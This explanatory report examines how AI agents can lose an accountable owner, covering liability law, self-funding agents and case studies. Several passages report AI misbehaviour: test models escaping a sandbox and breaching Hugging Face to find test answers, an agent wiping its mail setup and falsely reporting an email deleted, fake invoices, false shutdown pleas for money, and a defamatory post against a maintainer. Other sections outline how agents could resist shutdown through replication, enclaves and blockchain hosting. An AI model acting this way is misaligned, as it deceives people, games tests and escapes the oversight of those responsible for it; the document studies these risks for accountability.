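# How AI agents can become untethered from accountable parties: deliberate release, disappearance of the creator, and jurisdictional gaps

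## What does it mean for an AI agent to have no accountable party?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues goals by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or making payments. A chatbot can advise a hacker on how to break into a network, while an agent can carry out the break-in itself. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats the difference as one of degree. A system is more of an agent the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it plans for itself, and the more directly it acts on the world. Engineers turn a model into an agent by wrapping it in a modest layer of software, called scaffolding, that converts the model's text into commands for a browser, a mail program or a server.

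Most AI agents have an accountable party, a person or organisation that a court can hold responsible for what the agent does. An agent is untethered when it acts and nobody can both find and reach an accountable party. This can happen because someone set the agent free on purpose, because its creator died or vanished, or because its creator is beyond the court's reach. Some untethered agents are also ownerless, meaning that no owner exists any longer or that nobody can identify one. An agent can be untethered and still have an owner, for example one who lives openly in a country that ignores foreign judgments. Writers also speak of orphan, feral, principal-less or self-sovereign agents.

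### Who normally answers for an agent

Several parties are usually involved in building and running one agent, as an experiment from early 2026 illustrates. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave a group of agents email accounts, storage and almost unrestricted control of their own machines, then invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One of the agents, Ash, ran on Kimi K2.5, a model that anyone can download. The company that trained Kimi is the model company. OpenClaw, a free, open-source framework, turned the model into an agent, and whoever builds an agent from such parts is its developer. A researcher named Chris configured Ash and could change or withdraw its permissions. Chris was both Ash's owner and its operator, the person who starts and directs an agent. Ash ran on a virtual machine at the cloud company Fly.io, which was the host.

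One company can fill nearly all of these roles, as OpenAI does when it tests its own agents on its own models. At the other extreme, a hobbyist can download a model and start an agent on a rented server without the model company ever knowing.

Toner and colleagues describe three main standards American courts use to decide whether someone must pay for damage an agent does. Negligence, the most common, requires the victim to show that the defendant had a duty, took less than reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable despite taking reasonable care, but courts mostly reserve this standard for abnormally dangerous activities such as using explosives or owning wild animals. Product liability applies to commercial sellers whose products were defective when sold. The standard is close to strict liability for manufacturing defects and more like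 negligence for bad designs or missing warnings. Software companies have mostly escaped product liability for harm to their users, though there were signs in 2024 that this could change. A victim can bring all three claims over the same event.

These rules rest on an old idea that the user or the maker of a tool is responsible for the harm it does. If a driver runs someone over in a car that works properly, the driver is responsible. If the brakes fail because the factory fitted them badly, the manufacturer may be at fault. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, points out that this approach cannot assign responsibility when software has no human operator and no identifiable manufacturer.

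Employment offers another analogy. Under agency law, an employer can be liable for what an employee does on the job, and some scholars would treat the user of an AI agent the same way. Others have reservations, and the Georgetown report records disagreement among its authors. One difficulty is deciding who the employer would be. The user is the obvious candidate when the agent does roughly what the user asked, but much less so when it does something very different. The developer and the model company are then candidates too, and their wishes may conflict with the user's.

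All of these rules end in a judgment against a person or an organisation. Nobody can obtain one against the agent itself, because software has no legal personality, so it cannot own property, make contracts, or sue or be sued in its own name. An agent may control money, for instance through a crypto wallet, which stores digital money without a named account holder and opens to anyone with its secret key. But holding the key does not make the agent the legal owner, and a court would have nobody to summon. Legislatures could change this by creating a form of legal personality tailored to agents, as they did for corporations. Leibo and colleagues propose that courts proceed against an ownerless agent much as maritime courts proceed against a ship.

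### Four steps from harm to remedy

Four conditions must be met before a victim can get compensation or an authority can get a harmful agent switched off. Their ordering is a way to sort cases, and no court or statute sets them out in this form.

1. Someone traces the harmful act to an agent.
2. Someone traces the agent to a person or organisation.
3. That person or organisation still exists, and a court can bring them before it.
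4. The authorities can carry out the court's judgment.

The victim of an AI agent's act may not know that software was behind it, because an agent that sends an email or rents a server uses the same accounts and tools as a human would. Tracing the agent to a person is usually harder. Knowing which model the agent runs on is not enough, because one model can power any number of agents for any number of operators. Enforcing an award of damages requires assets that officials can seize, while enforcing an order to stop the agent requires someone who is still able to stop it.

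| How the agent became untethered | Where the chain breaks | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | Step 2, if the releaser stayed anonymous. With a known releaser, step 4 may fail, because that person may have given up the means of stopping the agent | A claim for money against a known releaser |
| Disappearance of the creator | Step 3: the person has died, the company has dissolved, or nobody can find them | A claim against the estate, or against another party such as the developer |
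| Jurisdictional gap | Step 3, if the court has no power over the creator; otherwise step 4, if foreign authorities will not enforce the judgment | Action against assets or hosts on the court's own territory |

Each party behind an agent has its own chain. If Chris had vanished during the experiment, Fly.io would still have had an address and the ability to shut down the virtual machine. Whether a host also owes the victim money is a separate question. An agent is therefore untethered only when the chain breaks for every party the law would hold responsible. That condition is hard to meet for an agent that runs on a commercial model and a large cloud service. A downloaded model removes one of these parties, since the model company may have no record that the agent exists.

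### Cases in which the owner is known

Much of the public argument about AI agents and responsibility concerns incidents in which everyone knows who the parties are. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, for example, a researcher named Natalie emailed a fictional password to Ash, an agent she did not own, and asked it to keep the secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email, but it had no tool for deleting messages. She kept pressing, and Ash raised the possibility of resetting the whole email account, asked her twice to confirm, and then wiped its local mail setup. Chris, who had spent a long time getting the mail to work, had to reinstall it by hand. The reset did not protect the secret, because the email was still in the mailbox at the provider, Proton, although Ash had reported it gone.

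Shapira and colleagues ask who is responsible in such a case and say that they do not have the answer. Responsibility could fall on Natalie, who made the request, on Chris's team, which had given the agent wide powers over its machine, or on OpenClaw's developers, who had built a framework in which a stranger's instructions could have this effect. In other tests the agents complied with most of what non-owners asked, and one handed over 124 email records. It is hard to decide how to divide responsibility among these parties, but all of them can be identified and found, and a court could hear them all and divide the loss.

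Loss of control is a separate matter. The best-known example is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where much of the AI world shares its models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, with their usual refusals reduced. The test environment had no direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the environment's code packages, then moved through the company's research network to a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test and got into its servers using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) puts the number of agents at about 700.

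Without outside help, Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and announced that an autonomous agent had broken in. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company could not say which model powered the agent. According to Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker*, the models seem to have been loose for roughly a week before anyone traced their origin, and Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI, whose security team had noticed the activity internally, came forward on 21 July. Tracing the agent to its owner therefore depended a good deal on a large company examining its own systems and publishing what it found. An anonymous individual running a downloaded model would have had little reason to do the same.

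Officials acted quickly once the owner was identified. On 3 August, fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). A public-interest law nonprofit sued the company in September, and California did the same on 16 November. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the state calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified.

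The facts can be hard to get even when there is a defendant. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports California's allegations that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI will lose. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and no human at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, no court had considered how to determine intent when a program is the intruder. On 5 August, an appeals court found Amazon unlikely to succeed in its claim that Perplexity's agents had broken the same statute, but those agents were acting for human users. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When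 AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents will harm third parties. British law may have a gap as well. Its hacking statute dates from 1990, and Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system should be an offence.

These disputes are about what a known defendant owes. Lopez notes that, unlike ownerless agents, these agents belonged to OpenAI, "so California knew whom to sue."

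### From responsibility gaps to ownerless agents

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of machines that learn cannot, in principle, predict what those machines will do, so it is wrong to hold them responsible for it. Traditional ideas of responsibility leave what he called a "responsibility gap". In his version the maker is known, but there is no good ground for blame. A legislature can close that gap with strict liability if it is willing to hold the maker liable without blame. But strict liability does not help when there is nobody to impose it on, so an untethered agent is a harder case than the one Matthias described.

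In *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents*, an episode of the Lawfare podcast (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, discusses agents that keep running after their creators have gone. One of the three traits he says make software an agent is that someone can set it going and forget it. An ordinary subscription requires the customer to keep paying, which provides a natural point to stop and leaves a trail of payments back to the customer. Buying ten years of computing in advance removes that regular checkpoint, and "whoever got it started might be long gone." He imagines a person who spends $500 on a bot that torments an enemy wherever the enemy appears online, and that carries on after its creator has forgotten the grudge. He compares such agents to space junk, which nobody is responsible for clearing up and which produces more junk when it collides.

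Leibo and colleagues start with an agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs (a self-sustaining agent) and does harm years after its owner's death. They expect cases with no identifiable owner to "inevitably become increasingly common", because owners die and because people can hide their control of an agent behind anonymous shell companies or decentralised networks. Their concern extends beyond spam and crime. For example, people might trust an agent to settle a certain kind of dispute and keep trusting it after its owner dies. The agent could work well for a long time and then become harmful because it, or the world around it, had changed.

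The word "inevitably" is stronger than the evidence. The paper describes plausible ways an agent could lose its owner, but gives no count of agents that have. Lopez, writing in November 2026, considers an agent that has copied itself to an independent server and holds funds that only it controls. He writes that no such system had yet been documented, although current technology did not rule one out. Lopez runs an institute that promotes legal and economic frameworks for AI and has reason to present the problem as current, which makes his admission that no case had been documented somewhat more credible.

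## How could an agent keep running with nobody looking after it?

An agent needs money, a computer to run on, access to an AI model, and accounts with the services it uses. Most agents get all of these from a person or a company, who can stop the agent by cancelling a payment card or closing an account. To run without that person or company, an agent has to keep these things or get them for itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the necessary technology already exists and that self-supporting agents are a near-term possibility.

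Money is the easiest resource for an agent to hold anonymously, because software can receive and spend funds through a crypto wallet without the proof of identity that a bank account requires.

An agent can also rent a computer with cryptocurrency. Some cloud companies accept it, and so do online marketplaces where data-centre operators and hobbyists lease out spare computing power. A seller can still ask who the customer is, but many of these marketplaces serve anyone who pays.

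The agent can buy access to a model from a company or run a downloaded copy on a rented computer. Some services that sell model access accept cryptocurrency. Running a downloaded copy requires more powerful hardware, but then no model company can cut the agent off.

Accounts are harder for an agent to get without a person. Banks ask for proof of a person's identity, and the social network X requires a verified phone number for accounts that use its developer tools. An account that a person opened may keep working after they have gone, but only until the service checks who is behind it.

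### When an agent pays its own way

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can sustain its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, without ongoing human participation. It has no real-time oversight or fixed sponsor. It can move or copy itself, which makes it hard for any single party to shut down, and it can change its behaviour when conditions change. The definition leaves open whether anyone is responsible for the agent. If its creator lived at a known address within reach of a court, the agent would still have an accountable party.

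The paper sets out four levels on the way there.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks using accounts and computing from a sponsor | The sponsor ends the program or withdraws access |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Earn enough to cover its costs, and hold and spend the money | The host shuts down the machine, whatever the agent's balance |
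| 3. Replication-persistent | Start working copies of itself on other machines | Hosts remove copies faster than new ones appear, or the agent's way of earning stops working |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and install changes to its own strategies and code | No single party, according to Qu and colleagues |

An agent reaches Level 2 when it breaks even. Over some period, such as a week, its expected revenue must at least equal its costs:

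expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

Inference costs are for running the model, tool costs are for outside services, and cloud costs are for rented computers and storage. Transaction costs are the fees for moving cryptocurrency, and retry costs are the money wasted on failed attempts.

Qu and colleagues report that a blogging agent published more than 2,000 posts and earned about $200 in a week, and that M2.5, a model from the company MiniMax, costs about $1 an hour to run. They do not combine these figures, but an agent with that income and that running cost would take in $200 over a 168-hour week, spend $168, and have $32 left for everything else. At $1.20 an hour, it would lose money before paying for anything else.

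Both figures are weak. The $200 comes from a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder, and people are more likely to post about a good week than a bad one. It amounts to about ten cents per article, paid through a platform that could change its terms. The $1 comes from MiniMax's own product announcement and applies only to certain configurations. The figures also describe different systems, and an agent running on M2.5 might not have earned the $200. The calculation shows only that the two sides of the inequality could be similar in size.

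Qu and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long, but argue that an agent doesn't have to be profitable at everything or all the time. An agent could support itself much more easily if it found a single profitable niche or ran for only ten hours a week. But an agent without savings could fail even if it earned more than it spent on average, because one bad week could leave it unable to pay its host.

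An agent also doesn't need to break even if somebody gives it enough money at the start, as in Zittrain's example of a bot with ten years of prepaid computing. Such a bot would be at Level 1 in Qu and colleagues' scheme because a sponsor paid for everything, yet it could keep running for years after the sponsor lost interest in it.

### Making copies faster than others remove them

A profitable agent on a single machine stops when the host turns the machine off. At Level 3, the agent spends some of its savings on other machines and starts copies there, and each copy can earn money and make more copies. Qu and colleagues say that persistence becomes practical when new copies appear faster than others take existing ones down, which they write as λ_spawn > λ_takedown.

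Meeting this condition does not guarantee survival. In the standard mathematical model of births and deaths, each copy produces new copies and disappears at fixed average rates. A line that starts with one copy dies out with probability λ_takedown/λ_spawn. If copies appear twice as fast as they disappear, half of these lines still die out, mostly early on. At the same rates, a line that starts with five copies has a 3% chance of dying out, because all five branches would have to fail.

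This model's assumption that copies disappear independently of one another overstates the agent's chances of survival. If every copy bought model access from the same company, that company could stop them all at once. Copies that earned money in the same way would also compete for the same customers, and a change in one platform's rules could bankrupt them all.

Who gets an agent's earnings matters for accountability. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: each copy keeps its own earnings, all copies share a wallet with the developer, or each copy keeps a private wallet and pays the developer a kind of tax. They expect the two that pay the developer to appear first, because they give people a reason to build such agents. If so, early self-sustaining agents will often have an owner who profits from them, whom investigators may be able to trace through the payments. Agents that keep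 all their earnings are more likely to come from people who release them for reasons other than profit.

### Secure enclaves and blockchain hosting

Whoever controls a computer can normally read and change anything on it. A host could therefore copy the key to an agent's wallet and take its money, or rewrite its instructions. A secure enclave prevents this by sealing off part of the processor, so that neither the operating system nor the machine's owner can see or alter what is inside. Intel, Arm and AMD have versions of the technology, and Nvidia has extended it to the graphics chips that run AI models. It also has ordinary uses, such as letting a hospital process patient records on rented computers without showing them to the cloud company.

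An enclave can also produce a cryptographic proof of which code it is running. This lets outsiders check that nobody has secretly changed the agent. Potential investors in an agent may value the proof because it can assure them that the developer won't empty its wallet.

Blockchains offer a different kind of protection. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and check, and a smart contract is a program stored on it. Each computer runs the contract by the same rules, so nobody, including its author, can alter or stop it unless the author built in a way to do so. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024) describes an early attempt to build an agent that runs this way. The program, which ran on an Ethereum test network in 2022, paid for copies of itself by selling digital collectibles, and people's purchases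 determined which versions spread. The stated aim was to make artificial agents that live for themselves and are not tools for humans.

A large language model is far too big to run this way. Developers usually keep the money and records on the blockchain and run the model on an ordinary computer, which somebody can turn off. For example, in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) built an agent that uses a tiny network of 416 numerical weights and whose identity a blockchain rechecks at every step. It ran for 2.36 days on a test network, and its host had to resume it twice. Suzuki notes that the operator of the host machine could still halt or seize the agent.

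Developers can make an agent harder to stop by combining these technologies. The agent runs in an enclave on a machine that belongs to one of many independent owners, and a smart contract handles the payments. If one owner drops out, the agent or the network can move the work to another owner's machine.

*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) argues that this arrangement spreads accountability across layers until it "systematically evaporates." Cable companies carry traffic without knowing what it is for, and internet providers pass on encrypted data. The computers that maintain a blockchain process every valid transaction and are penalized if they don't. The marketplace only matches customers with machines, and neither a machine's owner nor the maker of its chip can see into the enclave. Everyone involved has a reasonable excuse for not answering for what the agent does, and the agent itself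 has no legal personality.

This makes it harder to trace an agent to a person, since a host that would normally know what its customer was running may know very little. It also makes it harder to enforce an order to stop the agent, because even if a court identifies the developer, they may have no way to comply.

The argument also goes too far in other ways. An enclave hides an agent from the owner of the machine, but the owner can still unplug it. The agent then survives only if a copy of its data exists elsewhere and another host takes it on. The excuses of cable companies and chip makers also don't help the person who put the agent there. Whether that person remains liable is a separate question that doesn't depend on how many layers of technology lie underneath.

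Hu and Rong describe this kind of sovereignty as a matter of degree and note that agents still depend on token markets and computing providers, which could give regulators some leverage. But their main example of an agent that nobody can stop is weak. They state that even the developers of the Spore.fun project cannot terminate its agents, yet in a field study the year before, they had reported that the developers had a "kill switch" and could terminate any agent at will.

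### What happened to the Spore.fun agents

Spore.fun is one of the few attempts to let agents support themselves in public. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala, a network that rents out enclaves, launched it on 25 December 2024 as a survival contest. Each agent issued its own meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly to speculate. The agent promoted the coin on X and used the proceeds to pay for its computing.

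An agent could reproduce once its coin reached a total market value of $500,000. Its offspring received a copy of its settings with random changes, for example to how often it posted. An agent that missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, had to destroy itself and leave its remaining money to a common fund.

In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, most of them replies to other users, and traced the agents' finances on the Solana blockchain. They also held two hour-long interviews with core developers.

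The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six, four and one agents. By 18 May 2025, less than five months after the launch, all 13 descendants had died out and only the original was still running. Its coin had a market value of $1.1 million and its wallet held about $114,000.

Hu and Rong do not say why each descendant stopped running, but they describe a hostile environment. Automated traders known as snipers watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought up each new coin as soon as it appeared, which left the new agent without funds. The first launches failed this way. The developers then spread the money over seven launches and kept the one that snipers had affected least. Ordinary buyers complained, so the developers wrote a third version that abandoned any launch that looked suspicious.

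The study shows that software can issue a currency, pay its own computing bills from the proceeds and start new copies without a person approving each step. It provides much weaker evidence that agents can support themselves by doing useful work. All the income came from people speculating on coins during a boom, and one of the 14 agents survived. The developers rescued the experiment more than once, so the agents weren't really on their own.

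The survivor's balance may be the most important finding about persistence. At $1 an hour, $114,000 would pay for 13 years of operation if the agent could spend all of it. A single lucky period could fund an agent for much longer than anyone had planned to look after it. Truth Terminal, a chatbot by the researcher Andy Ayrey, had a similar windfall when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it the $50,000 in bitcoin it had asked for.

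None of these agents was untethered. Tong and the Phala team were publicly known as the makers of Spore.fun, and Ayrey as the creator of Truth Terminal.

### How close are agents to earning a living?

Freelance work is one of the more obvious ways for an agent to earn money honestly. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests how well agents do real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects worth more than $140,000 in total. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good.

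*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) found that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had raised the top score to 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the improvement came from a better setup, including a second agent that criticised the first one's work. These scores predate the latest models, so they probably understate what agents can do now.

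Scale AI gives the median value of a project as $200. If an agent had to fund itself through such work, succeeded 15.8% of the time, and was paid only for successes, it would earn roughly $32 per attempt at that price. The average project is worth about $580 because some projects are expensive. At that price the agent would earn about $92 per attempt, assuming that Fable 5 did equally well on cheap and expensive projects. The Center allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project and chose that limit so that most projects would stay below it. The agent would therefore probably lose money at the median price, though it might come close to breaking even at the average price.

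The benchmark supplies the projects, but a real freelancer also has to find clients and persuade them to pay. An unsupervised agent would also have to know when its work was good enough to send. The Center's automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators had passed 6.25%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and the 3D model it was supposed to have drawn was crude and misshapen.

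Several companies have tested agents more directly by giving them businesses to run. In April 2026 Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm, with people to serve the customers. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that about a month later the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of the money went on setup, but Mona had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

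Purely online businesses have done no better. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol ran an existing iPhone app for 24 hours. The app gained five users but no new revenue, and Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* puts the loss at $447. The company then gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue, according to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Most of the agents spent most of the time asleep. One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it never did, which Bottleneck Labs immediately voided.

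We can also check the figure of $1 an hour against that experiment. The seven agents used about $2,800 of inference in 72 hours, or roughly $5.60 an hour each, including the time they spent sleeping. At that rate, an agent would need to earn more than $900 a week to break even. The agents ran on leading models. A cheaper model would need to earn less, but it might also be worse at making money.

The most recent test, from Andon Labs, ended in early December. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, mainly because it spent little, but it made no sales. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports sales for other businesses, including four for Santa Picked Up, which lost $177, and two for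 Same Day Funeral Programs, which lost $503.

Three days is very little time to make a new business profitable, and many human founders would fail the same test. Andon Labs also banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds, rules that an unsupervised agent might ignore. The tests therefore don't rule out agents earning a living, but they show that, as of December 2026, some of the best models available could not do so quickly and honestly, even with a bank account and starting capital.

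Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue could drift into spam or fraud if those proved more profitable, even if its creator never intended this. The false invoices are an early sign that this could happen, although the agent that sent them made no money.

There is less evidence about whether agents would try to spread. According to Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not copy their weights, the files of numbers that make up a model, or try to find replacement computing power. Ball concludes that they were rogue but not sovereign, and expects agents that are both to appear sooner or later. The incident is weak evidence of whether those agents could have copied themselves, because they were looking for the answers to a test and had no obvious need to.

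### What such agents still depend on

Even an agent with a full wallet and a sealed enclave relies on companies that can refuse to serve it. The Spore.fun agents needed X to promote their coins, and X limits how much an account can post and can suspend bots it considers manipulative. In the field study, Hu and Rong also name the registrars that manage web addresses and the exchanges where coins trade. When Qwen 3.8 sent too many emails, its email providers blocked it, and it switched to sending invoices through Stripe, a payment company. Such companies might be able to stop an ownerless agent if they notice it and have a reason to act.

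In the business tests, people also arranged the things that are hardest to get without a name. Andon Labs supplied the bank accounts, debit cards and payment processing, and Bottleneck Labs gave its agents computers and money. An agent that had to get all of this itself would start from a worse position. It could hire people to help, but their wages would add to its costs. Qu and colleagues mention a website where agents can already hire people.

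An agent also depends on customers or donors for money. One funded by speculation on its coin needs people to keep buying the coin, and one that sells services needs clients who will pay a seller they cannot identify. An agent with large savings can run without new income for a while.

Agents still need maintenance. Qu and colleagues note that small errors accumulate over long tasks, and that an agent that rewrites its own instructions or strategies can lose abilities it had before. Outsiders can also damage an agent, as when internet trolls repeated an insult to one of the Spore.fun agents until it entered the agent's memory and the agent began to use it. When snipers ruined the first launches, it was the developers who worked out what had gone wrong and wrote the fix.

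## Who releases agents on purpose, and does release end their liability?

Most people who have deliberately reduced their control over an agent did so publicly, as an experiment or as art, and explained what they were giving up. This makes it possible to work out whom a victim could have sued.

### An agent whose makers did not know its password

The agent tee_hee_he went live on X on 29 October 2024, according to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*. It ran inside a secure enclave, posted every half hour, and could send and receive cryptocurrency. Its makers came from Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, a blockchain research group.

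Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains that the makers wanted to prove that no person was controlling the program's posts. Many accounts claim that an AI writes their posts, but anyone who knows the password can add or delete a post without readers noticing, and nobody can check a developer's promise to forget the password. The makers therefore had the program change the account's passwords inside the enclave, where they could not see the new ones, and produce a cryptographic proof that it had done so.

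They kept some control over the agent. The program would reveal the passwords to them after seven days, and the agent ran on a single machine that they could switch off at any time. It generated its text through OpenRouter, a company that sells access to models.

At one post every half hour, the agent could have published 336 posts in those seven days. X could have deleted them, but the agent's makers could not. If one post had falsely accused someone of a crime, the victim would have found someone to sue within minutes, because Nous Research announced the experiment on its website, listed six creators by their online handles and published the code. The victim could also have used the proof that the makers had locked themselves out as good evidence of what they had done.

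### Truth Terminal and the plan for it to own itself

Andy Ayrey, the New Zealand artist and researcher who created Truth Terminal, wants the chatbot to become independent of him. Most of the bot's money came from GOAT, a meme coin that someone launched and the bot promoted. The 1.93 million GOAT tokens in the bot's wallet rose in value to more than $832,000, according to IQ.wiki.

*Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes Truth Terminal as a chatbot that independently manages its own X account and wallet. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, describes it as less independent. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he says he selects among the branches of text the model produces and steers towards the novel ones. IQ.wiki quotes a post in which he says he manages the wallet and will transfer it to a legal entity. A court would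 probably give more weight to Ayrey's version, since he had no obvious reason to exaggerate his role. If he chose which text to publish, he could be liable for it as a publisher, whatever the model contributed.

*An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025), a BBC article, reports that Ayrey is building a non-profit foundation to protect the bot's autonomy until governments give AIs legal rights. According to dev.ua, the foundation is called the Truth Collective, dates from early 2025, and will manage the bot's cryptocurrency and intellectual property until AIs can own property and pay taxes. Hu and colleagues describe an earlier version of the plan, in which a board of trustees would guide the bot's development as guardians might guide a teenager.

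For now, this plan should make Truth Terminal easier to sue. A foundation has officers, an address and assets, and a court can order it to pay. The foundation's liability for the bot's posts depends on which responsibilities it has assumed, and moving the wallet does not erase Ayrey's liability for his earlier actions. An accountability gap would open only if the foundation later transferred everything to the bot, which current law does not allow.

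### Agents that beg and agents that pay rent

By September 2026, agents were sending strangers a wave of messages that begged for $20 and said the agents would be shut down without it (Tangermann, 2026, *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*). Some pretended to be children. If an agent really would be shut down without the $20, some operator or host can shut it down, and a victim may be able to find them. If the story is false, anyone who set the agent up to tell it could face a claim for fraud.

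*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that companies selling wallets for agents often claim a wallet lets an agent earn, spend and survive on its own. The survey distinguishes intelligence autonomy, the ability to make decisions without a person, from execution autonomy, the ability to keep running when a person wants it to stop. A wallet provides neither, and an operator can still turn off the server and be sued.

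Suzuki's blockchain agent from August 2026 had to pay to keep running. The program deducted a charge from the agent's account at every step, 168 times in one run, and the agent counted as alive only while its balance was positive. But the experiment covered only spending, with no real money at stake, and Suzuki published it under his own name.

Qu and colleagues expect some people to launch self-sustaining agents to make money and others to launch them as open-ended experiments, much as Bitcoin and the free-software project GNU began. Richard Stallman announced GNU under his own name, while Bitcoin's creator used the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto, so a victim would find it harder to identify a developer who followed Bitcoin's example. A developer who wants a share of the earnings also has trouble giving up control completely. Under the shared-wallet arrangement, for example, the developer can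 cut off funding to every copy by withdrawing the money, and a court could order them to do so.

None of these developers gave escaping tax or liability as a reason for release, although the legal scholar Fagan has considered owners who renounce an agent to avoid tax.

### The Matplotlib operator

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used free Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word blog post accusing him of bias and gatekeeping. AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* dates the incident to 11 February. Shambaugh disputed the post's claims and called it defamatory.

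Shambaugh tells the story in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his site, The Shamblog. With help from a reader, he charted the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where it had submitted its code. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This was good evidence that software was doing the work, but it didn't help identify who was running it.

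The operator came forward anonymously after six days. According to The Shamblog, they described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, on a virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They said they had supervised the agent with messages of five to ten words, including "you respond, dont ask me". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology, which was conditional on the experiment having harmed Shambaugh.

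Shambaugh roughly estimates a 75% chance that the agent attacked him without instructions to do so, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. Much of the evidence is gone. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server.

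Nothing has publicly identified the operator apart from their own decision to write to Shambaugh. He found a few clues to their location and demographic but kept them private to avoid starting a witch hunt.

A lawsuit might have got further, because American courts let people sue an unnamed defendant and then seek subpoenas to the companies that hold the defendant's account records. Judges often want to see some evidence for the claim before they unmask an anonymous speaker. GitHub, the server's host and the model companies might all have had useful records. Using several model companies made it harder for any one of them to see what the agent was doing, but it gave investigators more companies to ask who was paying.

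The operator could still stop the agent and eventually did, so this was not a full release. The case shows how close someone can come to one with ordinary anonymity, without an enclave or a blockchain.

### Why builders want to give up control

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying agents that their own makers cannot control, and asked why anyone would build one. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers also analysed ten public recordings, eight of them from a 2025 summit on AI agents and Ethereum.

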